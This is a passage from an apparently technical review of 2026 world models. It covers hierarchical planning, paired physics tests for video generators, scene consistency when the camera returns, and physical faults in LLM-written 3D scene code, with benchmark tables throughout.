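In this maze, a planner with one level succeeded in 18% of tasks, and a planner with three levels succeeded in 73% while using less computation. Adding a fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%. To find the cause of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues planned with only the bottom level of the three-level model but measured the distance to the goal in the top level's representation. This succeeded in 22% of tasks. A three-level planner with one shared representation did better, at a little over half of H-JEPA's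 score. Most of the gain therefore required planning at several timescales, and separate representations added to it.

Extra levels did not always help. The three-level planner did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were short and left it with only 58% of the one-level planner's training examples.

Zhang and colleagues trained H-JEPA on recordings of real robot arms and compared its planned paths with those of the human operators, but they have not yet used it to control a physical robot. A purely predictive one-level model scored zero because it learned to represent the easily predicted background instead of the arm. They fixed this by also training the model to infer which action led from one state to the next. Adding a second level then brought the planned paths closer to the operators'.

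Other work from late 2026 supports the general approach. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper model that proposes nearby states and a lower model that works out how to reach them, and reports a 135% improvement over planning with one level. The search still takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. WARP-JEPA replaces the refinement with a network that proposes good sequences in one pass.

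All these results concern how far ahead a model can plan. A planner could cross the maze every time without being able to predict what would happen if the ant became twice as heavy.

### World action models in 2026

World action models (WAMs) usually avoid most of this search because they output the robot's movements along with the forecast. Many are built on a pretrained video generator. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that this is a better starting point for physics than the vision-language model inside a VLA. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument because it develops the Cosmos video models.

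WAMs have the practical advantage of being able to learn from ordinary video. A recording of a person folding a towel contains no motor commands for a robot to copy, but a model can still learn to predict the next frames. In *SUAVE* (2026), training on robot video and on human video without action labels more than doubled the model's scores on real robot tasks compared with training from scratch, and roughly tripled them when conditions differed from those in training.

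The largest recent example is NVIDIA's GR00T 2, one of the models Docca (2026) announced on 9 November in *Practice Makes Precise*. Huxiu's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026) reports that it predicts future frames and robot actions together. Its training data included about 403,000 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view, but only 23,500 hours of people operating robots remotely. On 72 tasks with real robots, average progress rose from 50% to 70% as NVIDIA used more human video.

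GR00T 2 also succeeded in 40% of attempts at 50 tasks the robot had never performed, and in 95% after five demonstrations of each task. With a separate reasoning model to plan and check its work, it successfully assembled each of three kinds of toy 97 or 98 times out of 100. These are NVIDIA's own figures. The company planned to release the model's weights in December.

General-purpose models can now control robots too. Huxiu reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a benchmark of two-armed tasks and that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a different robot benchmark. But GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds per decision, about 150 times as long as the fast version of GR00T 2.

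Forecasting video also takes time, and *W2A* (2026) notes that most WAMs keep their video component running while the robot works. W2A uses a video model only as a teacher during training, then discards it. Balestriero's LeWAM keeps the forecasts but needs less computation, because it predicts internal representations and uses its own suggested actions as candidates for planning. Compared with earlier latent predictors, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and it planned 32 times faster.

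High success rates like these do not show that a WAM predicts the effect of weight or friction. In RoboAda's tests with much heavier objects, the two WAMs did no better than the VLAs. Testing this directly requires changing one physical detail and checking whether the forecast also changes.

### Changing one detail and comparing the two futures

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, May 2026) introduced such a test for video generators. It has 319 pairs of prompts, and each pair is based on a real frame from a car's camera or a robot lab. The two prompts in a pair differ in one physical detail, and neither includes the outcome. For example, a car might brake gently in one prompt and hard in the other. The generator makes a video for each, and the car should stop in a shorter distance in the second.

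A generator that produced the same smooth stop for both prompts could pass a plausibility test twice, because nothing looks wrong in either video. It would fail the paired test, which checks four things:

- the actions in the two videos differ as the prompts require;
- the movements match until the change takes effect, then separate as physics predicts;
- the background stays the same;
- the outcomes differ in the right direction.

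Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos and agreed with human labels 82% of the time, close to the 84% agreement between people. The table shows five of the nine generators.

| Generator | Physics, each video alone | Physics, as a pair | Correct difference in outcome | Overall paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 70.5% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 69.7% | 40.1% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
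| Seedance 2.0 | 74.0% | 28.8% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 52.0% | 14.1% | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 64.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 27.0% |

No generator scored above 52% overall, and even that overstates performance, because a quarter of the score is for keeping the background the same. A generator that made identical videos for two different prompts would score 25%. The four open models averaged 28%.

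Failures that are invisible in a single video, which Cai and colleagues emphasize, are a small share of the total. In 314 pairs, both videos passed every separate check, and only 13% of those pairs then failed on physics. The other paired failures came with a fault in at least one of the videos, such as an action that didn't follow the prompt.

Success depended heavily on what changed:

| What changed | Correct difference in outcome |
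|---|---|
| Force or degree of an action | 40.4% |
| Position of an action | 30.9% |
| Material or surrounding medium | 23.9% |
| Obstacles | 15.5% |
| Timing | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | 14.2% |

Object mass, a narrower category, scored lowest, at 7.4%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the generators respond more to how visible a change is than to how hard its physics is. Friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force, but hard acceleration produces dramatic movement that is common in training videos, while a slippery road looks much like a dry one until something slides. Visibility can't be the whole explanation, since obstacles are easy to see and still scored only 15.5%. The wording may also matter, because "accelerates hard" describes the movement itself, while the generator has to infer the movement from "icy road".

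The result fits the finding by Cui and colleagues that two objects in a generated video tend to behave too much alike. Cai and colleagues' result applies to generators controlled by text. They did not test models that take motor commands.

### Why mass is hidden in passive video

Newton's second law, $F = ma$, explains part of the trouble with mass. When an object falls freely, the only force on it is its weight, $mg$, so

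$$mg = ma \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = g$$

Mass cancels out of the equation for a falling ball, so a 1-kilogram ball and a 2-kilogram ball fall at the same rate. The equation for a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling doesn't contain mass either, so training on videos of the lamp could teach a model how it swings but not how heavy it is.

The effect of a push depends on the object's mass, since $a = F/m$. But a video shows only the acceleration. A cart speeding up at 2 m/s² could weigh 2 kilograms and be under a force of 4 newtons, or weigh 1 kilogram and be under a force of 2 newtons. The changes in speed during a collision also show how many times heavier one object is than the other, but not how many kilograms either weighs. To work out an object's mass in kilograms from its motion, a model has to know the force. Otherwise it has to rely on clues such as the object's material or the strain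 on a person's face.

Robot controllers are designed to keep the arm on course whatever it carries. *FoLaSim* (Gu and Yan, 2026) shows that, as a result, a load shows up in the effort of the arm's motors rather than in its motion. The motors push harder the further the arm is from its target, just as the grippers press harder the further they are from their commanded width. If $k$ is the force per metre of distance, the arm sags by $mg/k$ under a load of weight $mg$. A 47-gram wrench weighs about 0.46 newtons. With $k$ at 100 newtons per metre, the arm sags by 4.6 millimetres, and with a controller ten times as stiff it sags by less than half a millimetre. The motors supply the extra 0.46 newtons in both cases.

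Gu and Yan found this pattern on a real arm carrying either a 6-gram block or a 47-gram wrench. Under the same commands, the wrench changed the joint angles by 0.33°, three times as much as the block did. Its effect on motor load was ten times the block's at the shoulder and forty times at the wrist. A model trained only on camera images would miss most of this evidence, even though the robot has already measured it.

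### Separating an object's appearance from its physics

In ordinary video, appearance and physics are correlated, so a model that correctly predicts a robot's movement may have learned how the robot responds to force, or only how similar-looking robots usually move. The simulator FoLaSim separates appearance from physics by creating matched pairs of machines, called "twins".

The simulator can make a twin that looks different but obeys the same law by replacing every part of a robot with a plain box that has the same mass, balance point and resistance to turning. This twin responds to its motors exactly as the original does. The simulator can also change the law while keeping the robot's appearance. If every moving part becomes 1.4 times as dense, and friction and damping increase to match, the robot moves as before when left alone but responds less to its motors. In one simulation, a four-legged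 robot walked 1.71 metres, while its denser twin walked only 0.96 metres under the same controller.

Gu and Yan test a model by showing it a recording of one machine and then asking it to predict how another will move. If the model has learned the physics, a machine that looks different but obeys the same law should help it more than one that looks the same but obeys a different law. Small models passed this test when they were trained on such machines and given exact positions instead of images. Data from a machine that obeyed the same law cut their errors from 7–34 thousandths of a radian to 2–5.

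Four video models that had not trained on the twins (LingBot-VA, BWM, Ctrl-World and Cosmos3-Nano) failed to adjust when the law changed. Three of them could take a recording as evidence, and a recording of a machine that looked the same helped them more than a recording of one that obeyed the same law. But the test's abstract, flat mechanisms were very unfamiliar to them. BWM added robot arms to the picture, and Ctrl-World drew an arm across the mechanism. These failures are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could adjust to a heavier load on a robot like those in their training data.

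Gu and Yan also tested what kind of training helps by training an image model on simulated mechanisms, with five runs per dataset. When the training data included machines that looked the same but differed in density, evidence with the right law reduced the model's error in all five runs, compared with two of five when density stayed fixed. The reduction was small, at about 5%.

The effect was much larger for a compact model that predicts a robot arm's joint angles instead of video. Gu and Yan trained it in simulation on arms with varied weights and motor responses. Its average error was 0.06° with a recording of the same arm, 0.27° with no recording, and 0.48° with a recording of an arm that followed a different law. The same network trained on only one law did not use the recordings. Conventional physics engines, calibrated on the same recordings, were about twice as accurate but took roughly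 2,000 to 12,000 times as long to make a batch of predictions.

Without further training, the compact model then helped set the speed of a real arm. It predicted the result of several command speeds, and a planner picked the one with the best balance of speed and accuracy. Across three reaching tasks, the chosen commands reduced the measured penalty for slow or inaccurate movement by 23%, and each was the best of the options tried. However, the model received no earlier recording of the real arm and no readings of motor load. It could not infer that the arm was carrying a wrench, so its predictions relied on how such arms generally respond in the varied simulations used for training.

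## Do generated worlds keep their layout when the camera moves or returns?

The best interactive world models of 2026 can keep a scene recognisable for about a minute, but the layout often changes when the camera leaves and comes back, especially from a new angle. In a November 2026 test of eight models, Google's Genie 3 scored highest, with 0.82 out of 1 for geometry when the camera returned to a familiar view and 0.52 when it reached a new one. The test did not include its successor, Genie 4. A high consistency score doesn't mean that the physics is right, because a world is easiest to keep consistent when nothing in it moves.

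### Two tests of a stable scene

The stricter test of spatial consistency checks whether frames from different camera positions could all show one rigid scene. In a simple camera that faces straight ahead, a point appears at the horizontal position

$$u = f\,\frac{X - c}{Z}$$

Here $u$ is the number of pixels to the right of the picture's centre, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $X$ is the point's sideways position, $c$ is the camera's sideways position and $Z$ is the distance to the point.

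Suppose the focal length $f$ is 1,000 pixels and a window latch is in the centre of the first frame. The camera slides 1 metre to the right and the latch moves 250 pixels to the left, so it must be 4 metres away. After another metre, it should be 500 pixels left of centre. If the generated frame shows it at 440, no single position fits all three frames. The reprojection error is the distance between where a point appears and where the fitted scene puts it, which here is 60 pixels. Software fits many points and frames together and averages the remaining error.

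The first two frames alone could not have revealed this fault, because any leftward shift of the latch between them would be correct for some distance from the camera. Two frames are enough to reveal a shift up or down, since the camera stayed level.

A revisit test compares how a place looks before the camera leaves and after it returns. It resembles the object permanence tests with hidden balls, except that the camera looks away instead of a screen blocking the view. It is good at detecting drift, in which small errors add up. Suppose the camera turns in a full circle in twelve steps of 30°, and the generator draws every turn 1° short. One such error moves the centre of the picture by only about 17 pixels. After the full circle, the scene is 12° out, and an object that began at the centre is 213 pixels away from it. If the errors were random in direction, they would partly cancel, leaving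 a typical error of about 3.5°, or 60 pixels.

The two tests detect different faults. A room can look the same each time the camera returns even if its walls never fit together. A video can also have a low reprojection error from moment to moment but show a different room when the camera returns.

### Why frame-by-frame generation loses the scene

Interactive world models generate video piece by piece because the user's next action isn't known in advance. Each new piece depends on what information from earlier pieces is still available to the model. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison noted in *Genie 2* that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground made Oasis lose the player's surroundings and create a new world. A frame full of sky contains no trees or hills, so the model couldn't use it to restore them.

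A longer context delays this problem. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in August 2025, uses up to a minute of earlier footage, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. If the camera stays away longer, the model can no longer use the original view.

Even a long context consists mostly of the model's own output, so a mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. In *LongWM-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made models return to the same place repeatedly during videos of one to three minutes. For 10 of the 11 models with scores, each return looked more like the previous return than like the original view. This is consistent with later frames building on earlier mistakes, although consecutive returns are also closer together in time.

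The usual design also stores no geometry, such as the latch being 4 metres away, so the network has to work out the distance again from pictures whenever the view changes.

### More frames, selected frames or a stored scene

The most direct way to preserve a layout is to let the model use more past frames. At Genie 3's 24 frames per second, a minute contains 1,440 frames. If a model compares each new frame with all earlier ones, the total computation grows with the square of the video's length, so three minutes take nine times as much as one. Many interactive models therefore shorten the record of past frames. Zing-World 0.5 keeps the opening of the video and the most recent stretch, while SANA-WM condenses part of the past into a running summary. Both methods save computation, but any detail missing from the shortened record has to be generated again and may not match the original.

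Another remedy is to store earlier frames and retrieve only the useful ones. HY-WorldPlay and Matrix-Game 3 use the camera's position and direction to find past frames that overlap with the view they will generate next. This method gives the model less to process but depends on accurate camera tracking. A retrieved frame also shows the scene from the old angle and brings back any mistakes it contains.

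Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *SceneMemBench*, compared these designs on 600 recorded camera paths through 33 static computer-generated scenes. To separate memory from accumulated errors, they gave every model the same recording and had it generate only the final movement, which brought the old scene back into view. Two of the four types of return ended at a view from the recording, while the other two showed a familiar part of the scene from a new position.

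The table shows the average error in depth (the distance to each visible surface) after correcting for overall scale. For the last column, the model generated the whole video itself, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the geometry from 0 to 1.

| Model | How it keeps the past | Depth error, seen view | Depth error, new view | Geometry in full video, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-WorldPlay | Retrieves frames | 20.6% | 46.2% | 0.38 |
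| Matrix-Game 3.5 | Retrieves and aligns patches of frames | 26.8% | 43.7% | 0.13 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | Retrieves frames | 29.5% | 51.3% | 0.37 |
| SANA-WM | Running summary and attention | 36.4% | 80.5% | 0.16 |
| LingBot-World-v2 | Managed cache | 40.0% | 62.5% | 0.16 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | Opening and most recent footage | 45.4% | 61.0% | 0.07 |

The three models that retrieve past frames or patches had the three lowest depth errors on both tasks. This is good evidence that retrieval helps, though the models also differ in their training. The depths are estimates that another network made from single pictures. Depth error is a rougher measure than reprojection error, which neither SceneMemBench nor LongWM-Bench includes in its scores.

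The two depth columns are not strictly comparable, because for seen views Si and colleagues looked for the best-matching true frame near the intended end point. New views were still harder when they applied the same rule to both. In 80 additional returns to seen views, the models did better on average than they did for new views on all six of the study's measures.

Matrix-Game 3.5 had the lowest depth error for new views when it started from a true recording, but one of the lowest geometry scores when it generated the whole video. Its memory worked well with good frames. In a fully generated video, the camera may not follow the commands exactly, and the picture may have deteriorated before the camera starts to return.

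The third remedy is to store the scene in three dimensions. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) creates worlds from text, images, video or rough layouts and exports them as meshes or Gaussian splats. A mesh is a surface made of small flat pieces, and Gaussian splats are soft coloured blobs with fixed positions in space. Ordinary graphics software can draw the scene from any angle. The latch has one stored position, so it will be in the same place whenever the camera returns.

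A stored scene preserves mistakes as well as correct layout. If the system puts a wall half a metre too far away, the wall will stay there from every viewpoint. The system also has to fill in surfaces that the original picture didn't show. Movement is harder still, because the system has to update the stored scene whenever something in the world changes.

World Labs' newer system combines elements of these approaches. *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that generates up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path and can also output explicit 3D. According to the company's technical report, the model produces one frame at a time from all earlier frames, real or generated. It represents the world as pictures labelled with their camera positions and times, so it has to keep the views consistent without a finished 3D model.

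### What developers report about Genie 4 and Atlas

Google DeepMind released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Users can explore a generated world and change it with text while it runs.

Reports differ on how long Genie 4's worlds last. Google DeepMind's page *Genie 4* gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction. Huxiu's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) cites The Verge as reporting up to two minutes of coherent scenes, twice as long as the public version of Genie 3. Genie 3's limit has since risen from 60 seconds to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026). The figures may describe different versions of the service, but Google DeepMind's page is the best source for what the company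 offers.

A session's time limit does not measure the model's memory, since a three-minute session could lose the layout of a room after ten seconds. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details and object permanence in Genie 4 can drift, and that this becomes more noticeable in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around the scene.

Genie 4 also gets help from Gemini models. In Huxiu's example of a kitchen fire, Gemini's planning is meant to make smoke appear and the sprinklers come on in a sensible order. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon passes its plan to Genie 4 as text captions. Captions can help with the order of events, but they contain little information about exactly where the stove was before the camera turned away.

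World Labs makes stronger claims about geometry for Atlas, which it released on 12 November. It describes the model's camera control as "pixel-perfect" and reports that Atlas reconstructs real scenes better than specialised systems. These are the company's own results. SceneMemBench and LongWM-Bench tested neither World Labs' systems nor Genie 4, so they can't show which company's worlds are more stable.

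### What independent tests found

Genie 3 has independent scores from Si and colleagues, who gave eight models an opening picture and a series of movements, then compared the first frame with the frame generated when the camera returned. They tested 30 cases of each kind of return. The three best models scored as follows on whether the two frames showed the same scene and whether the geometry matched.

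| Model | Same scene, seen view | Geometry, seen view | Same scene, new view | Geometry, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

All three models were much better at producing a recognisable scene than at keeping its geometry. Genie 3 sometimes even returned to a visibly different place. It scored highest, but its lead is somewhat uncertain because Google made both Genie 3 and the model that judged the videos. Human ratings broadly supported the judge's preferences, but agreement was lower for some of the new views. Before scoring a video, the test checked only that the camera had moved recognisably, not that it had followed the whole route.

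LongWM-Bench tests longer sessions, with 300 tasks that last 60 to 180 seconds, compared with 2 to 10 seconds for videos in WorldScore, a 2025 benchmark. Half of the tasks involve returning to earlier places, by routes that range from turning on the spot to walking in a closed loop. The first score in the next table measures how closely each return resembles the original view, with more weight on returns after a longer time. It compares the features an image-recognition network extracts from the two frames, so a score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of returns were correct. The second column is the share of commanded turns that the camera carried out.

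| Model | Resemblance on return | Correct turns | Physical plausibility | Ongoing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra 2.0 | 79.8 | 95.9% | 36.6 | 12.9 |
| Cosmos 3 | 79.3 | 23.6% | 36.3 | 10.6 |
| Alaya-EVOKE | 69.5 | 42.7% | 63.1 | 29.7 |
| DreamX-World | 68.9 | 90.3% | 46.1 | 35.7 |
| HappyOyster | 62.8 | 93.3% | 50.7 | 21.8 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 39.4 | 95.6% | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 24.8 | 90.2% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
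| Genie 3, up to 60 s | not available | not available | 67.4 | 21.6 |

Lyra 2.0 has the most convincing result, because it turned the camera as instructed and still showed much the same scene on return. Cosmos 3 scored almost as high for resemblance but carried out fewer than a quarter of the turns, and a model needs little memory to show the same view again if the camera has barely turned away. Across the benchmark, videos with more motion also tended to score lower on returns.

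Smooth video is not evidence that a model can reproduce a place when the camera returns to it. Lyra 2.0 and Matrix-Game 2.0 both scored about 79 for keeping the main subject's appearance stable during the video, but when the camera returned to a place, one scored 79.8 and the other 24.8.

Matrix-Game 3 was among the best models in SceneMemBench, where videos last up to a minute, but scored poorly on returns in LongWM-Bench. LongWM-Bench's longer sessions may be the reason, though the two benchmarks also use different scenes and scores. Within LongWM-Bench, longer tasks did not lower every score. The views Echo-WM generated on returning resembled each other much less in the longest tasks than in the shortest (49.1 versus 72.7), but they resembled the original view about equally in both.

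A model can also score fairly high on resemblance even when the layout changes. In a separate analysis of 100 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found drift in the geometry or layout of 75% of videos from Alaya-EVOKE, which ranked third for resemblance on return. Gemini saw 20 frames from each video, so it may have missed some faults and misread others.

A model with sharp pictures or little movement gets high similarity scores at any point in a video. *R2M-Bench* (2026), which has 300 cases and covers seven models, tries to correct for this by comparing each return with other pairs of frames from the same video, including frames close together in time, to see whether the model preserved the revisited place in particular. *WorldMemBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that memory got worse over successive returns and that no model was best on all four of the benchmark's dimensions.

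There is still no agreed benchmark standard. Science and Technology Daily reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks and found the field fragmented, with some organisations both setting the tests and competing in them. LongWM-Bench has a similar link because several of its authors work at Alibaba, which makes HappyOyster, one of the models tested. HappyOyster did not come first for returns, physical plausibility or ongoing change.

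### A stable layout can hide wrong physics

Reprojection error measures whether points fit a rigid scene, so it assumes that each point stays still. A cup dropped from 1 metre should land after about 0.45 seconds. If the generator leaves the cup hanging in the air, its position never changes and its reprojection error is zero. If the cup falls correctly, its motion counts as error unless the test excludes the cup.

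On LongWM-Bench, Lyra 2.0 came first for resemblance when the camera returned, but it scored only 36.6 for physical plausibility, which covers gravity, support, collisions and solid boundaries. It scored 12.9 for ongoing change, which covers processes such as flowing and melting. The best score for ongoing change was 35.7, and 8 of the 12 models scored below 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the plausibility and ongoing change scores using checklists for each scene. When Wang and colleagues combined the two scores with one for cause and effect, the resulting ranking of ten models closely matched the ranking from human judges.

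Genie 3 had the highest plausibility score, 67.4, but scored only 21.6 for ongoing change. Its videos stopped at 60 seconds, so it may have had an easier task than models that had to continue for three minutes.

A revisit test can penalise correct physics. If the camera leaves a burning candle and comes back ten minutes later, the candle should be shorter. SceneMemBench avoids this by using static scenes, while WorldMemBench has separate checklists for events that should change something. A model that does well only on the static part may have learned to keep everything unchanged.

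Storing the scene in 3D doesn't solve this problem, because a mesh describes a vase's shape but not its weight or what holds it up. If the system places the vase a centimetre above the shelf, every view will be consistent, but the vase will still have no support. Scenes written as code also have exact coordinates and can contain the same mistake.

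## Why can code that runs produce a scene that cannot stand?

A language model can write a program that builds a whole room without an error but leaves some of the furniture floating or overlapping. An ordinary run tests the code but does not check whether the objects touch. In a November 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra left furniture hovering above the floor in two of the first eight scenes it wrote. On another benchmark that month, 98% of its layout programs ran, but they averaged only 59 out of 100 on physical checks. Measuring the finished geometry and repairing the faults helps a lot, although a part with gaps at its joints can still pass.

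### What a successful run leaves unchecked

A scene script tells a program such as the 3D editor Blender what shapes to make and where to put them. When the script runs, the Python interpreter rejects broken syntax, and the software rejects functions that don't exist and many arguments of the wrong type. Calling plausible-sounding functions that the software did not have was models' most frequent error in *VoxelCodeBench* (Zheng and Bordes, 2026). These checks don't catch a wrong coordinate, because any number is a valid position.

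Suppose a script builds a table from these values, in metres:

```python
leg_height = 0.70
top_thickness = 0.04
top_centre = 0.75
```

The script runs, but the tabletop floats 30 mm above the legs. The script puts the middle of the tabletop at 0.75 m, which is a normal height for a table's upper surface, so the mistake is easy to make. Half the tabletop's thickness is 0.02 m, so its underside is at 0.73 m, while the legs end at 0.70 m. The tabletop stays in the air because Blender leaves each object where the script puts it unless the script also sets up a physics simulation.

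The tabletop touches the legs only if

$$z_{\text{centre}} = h_{\text{legs}} + \frac{t}{2} = 0.70 + 0.02 = 0.72$$

where $h_{\text{legs}}$ is the height of the legs and $t$ is the thickness of the top. Putting this formula in the script, instead of a fixed number, also protects the table from later edits. If someone lengthens the legs to 0.75 m, the formula raises the top with them. With the centre fixed at 0.75 m, the legs would end up 20 mm inside the top.

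A checker can find both faults by measuring the vertical gap:

$$g = z_{\text{object}} - z_{\text{support}}$$

A positive $g$ is a gap and a negative $g$ is an overlap. *ReWorldBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures $g$ at many points on an object's lower surface. Where required, it checks each foot separately, so that it detects a foot in the air even when another is on the floor. For a sofa in one of its living rooms, it allows a gap of up to 20 mm and an overlap of up to 5 mm. By that rule, the 30 mm gap under the tabletop would fail, but a 15 mm gap would pass.

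Objects can also collide sideways. The simplest test puts an imaginary box around each object and computes the overlap along each axis:

$$o = \min(a_{\max}, b_{\max}) - \max(a_{\min}, b_{\min})$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two boxes' extents along that axis. The boxes share space only if $o$ is positive on all three axes. This test gives false alarms. For example, a chair pushed under a table is inside the table's box without touching the table. Checkers therefore use boxes to rule out pairs that are clearly apart, then examine the actual surfaces of the rest.

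A checker can test whether a point is inside an object by drawing a line outwards from the point and counting how many times the line crosses the object's surface. An odd number means the point is inside. The method needs a closed surface, because a shape with a missing face has no definite inside, even if it looks complete from most angles.

The checker also needs data on which pieces belong to the same object. A table leg that enters the tabletop may be a proper joint, while a chair back that enters it is a collision, and both appear as intersecting surfaces. In the part of ReWorldBench where models arrange ready-made objects, each object comes with a list of its pieces, which removes this ambiguity.

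### Cloth that only looks draped

In *SoftPAT3D*, Shu, Longhini and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with their own system, which generates scenes with cloth and other soft objects. GPT-6 Astra wrote a Blender script for each of 32 prompts, such as a beach towel on a wooden bench. Twenty-nine of the scripts produced a scene with at least one object that the model had labelled as soft. The other three produced no geometry or labelled nothing as soft.

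Only three of the 32 scripts added Blender's cloth simulation, and one of those produced no geometry. The other 29 shaped the folds with a formula, so a blanket's wrinkles looked convincing but did not depend on the chair beneath it.

| | GPT-6 Astra | SoftPAT3D |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes scored | 29 | 34 |
| Edges of soft objects that cut through something else, per 1,000 | 40.2 | 0.0 |
| Scenes with no such edges | 14 | 34 |
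| Soft objects without support | 5 of 74 | 0 of 43 |
| Scenes that matched the prompt, according to a VLM | 19 | 22 |
| Scenes that passed every check | 7 | 21 |

This difference was barely visible in the pictures. When GPT-5.4 rated pictures of 11 of the scenes for physical plausibility, Astra's averaged 81 out of 100 and SoftPAT3D's 87. A picture can't show the part of a blanket that is inside an armchair, because the armchair hides it. Shu and colleagues had to cut vertical sections through the scenes to make the overlaps visible.

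Two pieces of furniture hovered above the floor, an armchair by 12 mm and a bench by 31 mm. An object is supported only if an unbroken chain of contacts connects it to the ground, so a towel lying correctly on that bench is unsupported too. The paper reports hovering furniture only for the first eight scenes, so the overall rate is unknown.

The support test is also lenient. It treats objects within 20 mm of each other as touching, so the armchair would count as standing on the floor. The test for floating objects has the same limit. Astra's blanket for a rocking chair did not cut through any object, and it did not count as floating even though none of its measured points came within 5 mm of another object.

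### Good at edits, worse at finding faults

ReWorldBench covers a wider range of tasks. A model rebuilds a scene from pictures, arranges ready-made objects to match a picture, or edits an existing scene. The benchmark has 50 indoor and outdoor scenes and 200 tasks, and eight models had up to an hour for each task.

The table shows results from the layout and editing tasks. A program that didn't run scored zero on the physical checks, which test for overlaps, missing support and bad attachments. For fault repair, the researchers planted errors in a scene, and the score is roughly the share the model fixed. The last column shows how often the model refused a request that no arrangement could satisfy.

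| Model | Layout programs that ran | Layout, physical checks | Basic editing | Fault repair | Refused impossible request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 67.6 | 84.0 | 61.5 | 95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 59.2 | 72.5 | 40.0 | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 58.5 | 90.0 | 37.0 | 35% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 96% | 52.3 | 75.0 | 29.0 | 20% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 96% | 51.0 | 81.5 | 32.0 | 15% |
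| Qwen3.8-Max | 96% | 42.7 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72% | 32.8 | 88.0 | 29.5 | 50% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78% | 31.9 | 74.0 | 36.5 | 5% |

Every model was much better at carrying out an edit than at finding a fault. In one type of failure, a model put a floating chair back on its support but left an overlap elsewhere in the scene. Yet the models could detect at least some collisions, since they scored between 67 and 86 when a requested move required them to find and shift whatever was in the way.

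The refusal scores depend partly on how readily a model refuses, even though the instructions allowed refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on feasible edits, where a refusal scored zero, so it was not simply refusing everything. It also ran in a different agent program from the other seven models, which may have affected its results.

An edit can succeed and still damage the scene. In a hair salon scene, GPT-6 Astra made all the moves requested in the first stage but left a wash unit 12 mm above the floor and pushed the base of a chair into a mat. One possible cause is that the script kept the objects' old heights when it moved them across an uneven floor.

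Physical scores were much higher when models built every object themselves from pictures, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 88.7. But an AI judge looked for violations in that task, whereas fixed rules measured them in the other, so the two scores are not comparable. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a scene would stand, because the checks measure contact and overlap but not balance. A block could pass them with its centre of mass past the edge of its support.

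### Why a nearly correct layout can still fail

Small errors matter more when a scene has to satisfy many conditions at once. *VIGOR* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with factory layouts. A model had to place eleven items, including machines and their attached parts, in a 7.5 by 7 metre space. Each layout went through 94 checks for collisions, clearance around equipment, distance from the boundary and a free main aisle.

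If a model passed each check 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass all 94 in only about 15% of layouts:

$$0.98^{94} \approx 0.15$$

Real errors are not independent, because fixing one can create another. For example, moving a machine out of the aisle may push it too close to its neighbour.

GPT-5.5 passed every check in 11.7% of layouts and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed them all in 84.0%, although it was among the weakest models on ReWorldBench's layout task. VIGOR, which combines a small fine-tuned model with automatic repair, reached 96.9%. The comparison favours VIGOR because the other models had one attempt and no repair stage.

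VIGOR's repair stage uses ordinary search instead of a language model. It first moves individual machines out of the aisle, away from the boundary, or away from each other. If faults remain, it groups the conflicting machines and tries moving several together. It reruns the checks after each change.

| Version | Layouts that passed every check |
|---|---|
| Original model with both kinds of repair | 0% |
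| Fine-tuned model without repair | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned model, individual repair only | 56.9% |
| Fine-tuned model, group repair only | 81.4% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 96.9% |

The repairs accounted for most of the improvement, but only when the first draft was already close to correct. They could not fix the original model's layouts at all. The test layouts used the same inventory and kind of workspace as the training data, so the result may not hold for other rooms.

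### One correct shape does not predict the next

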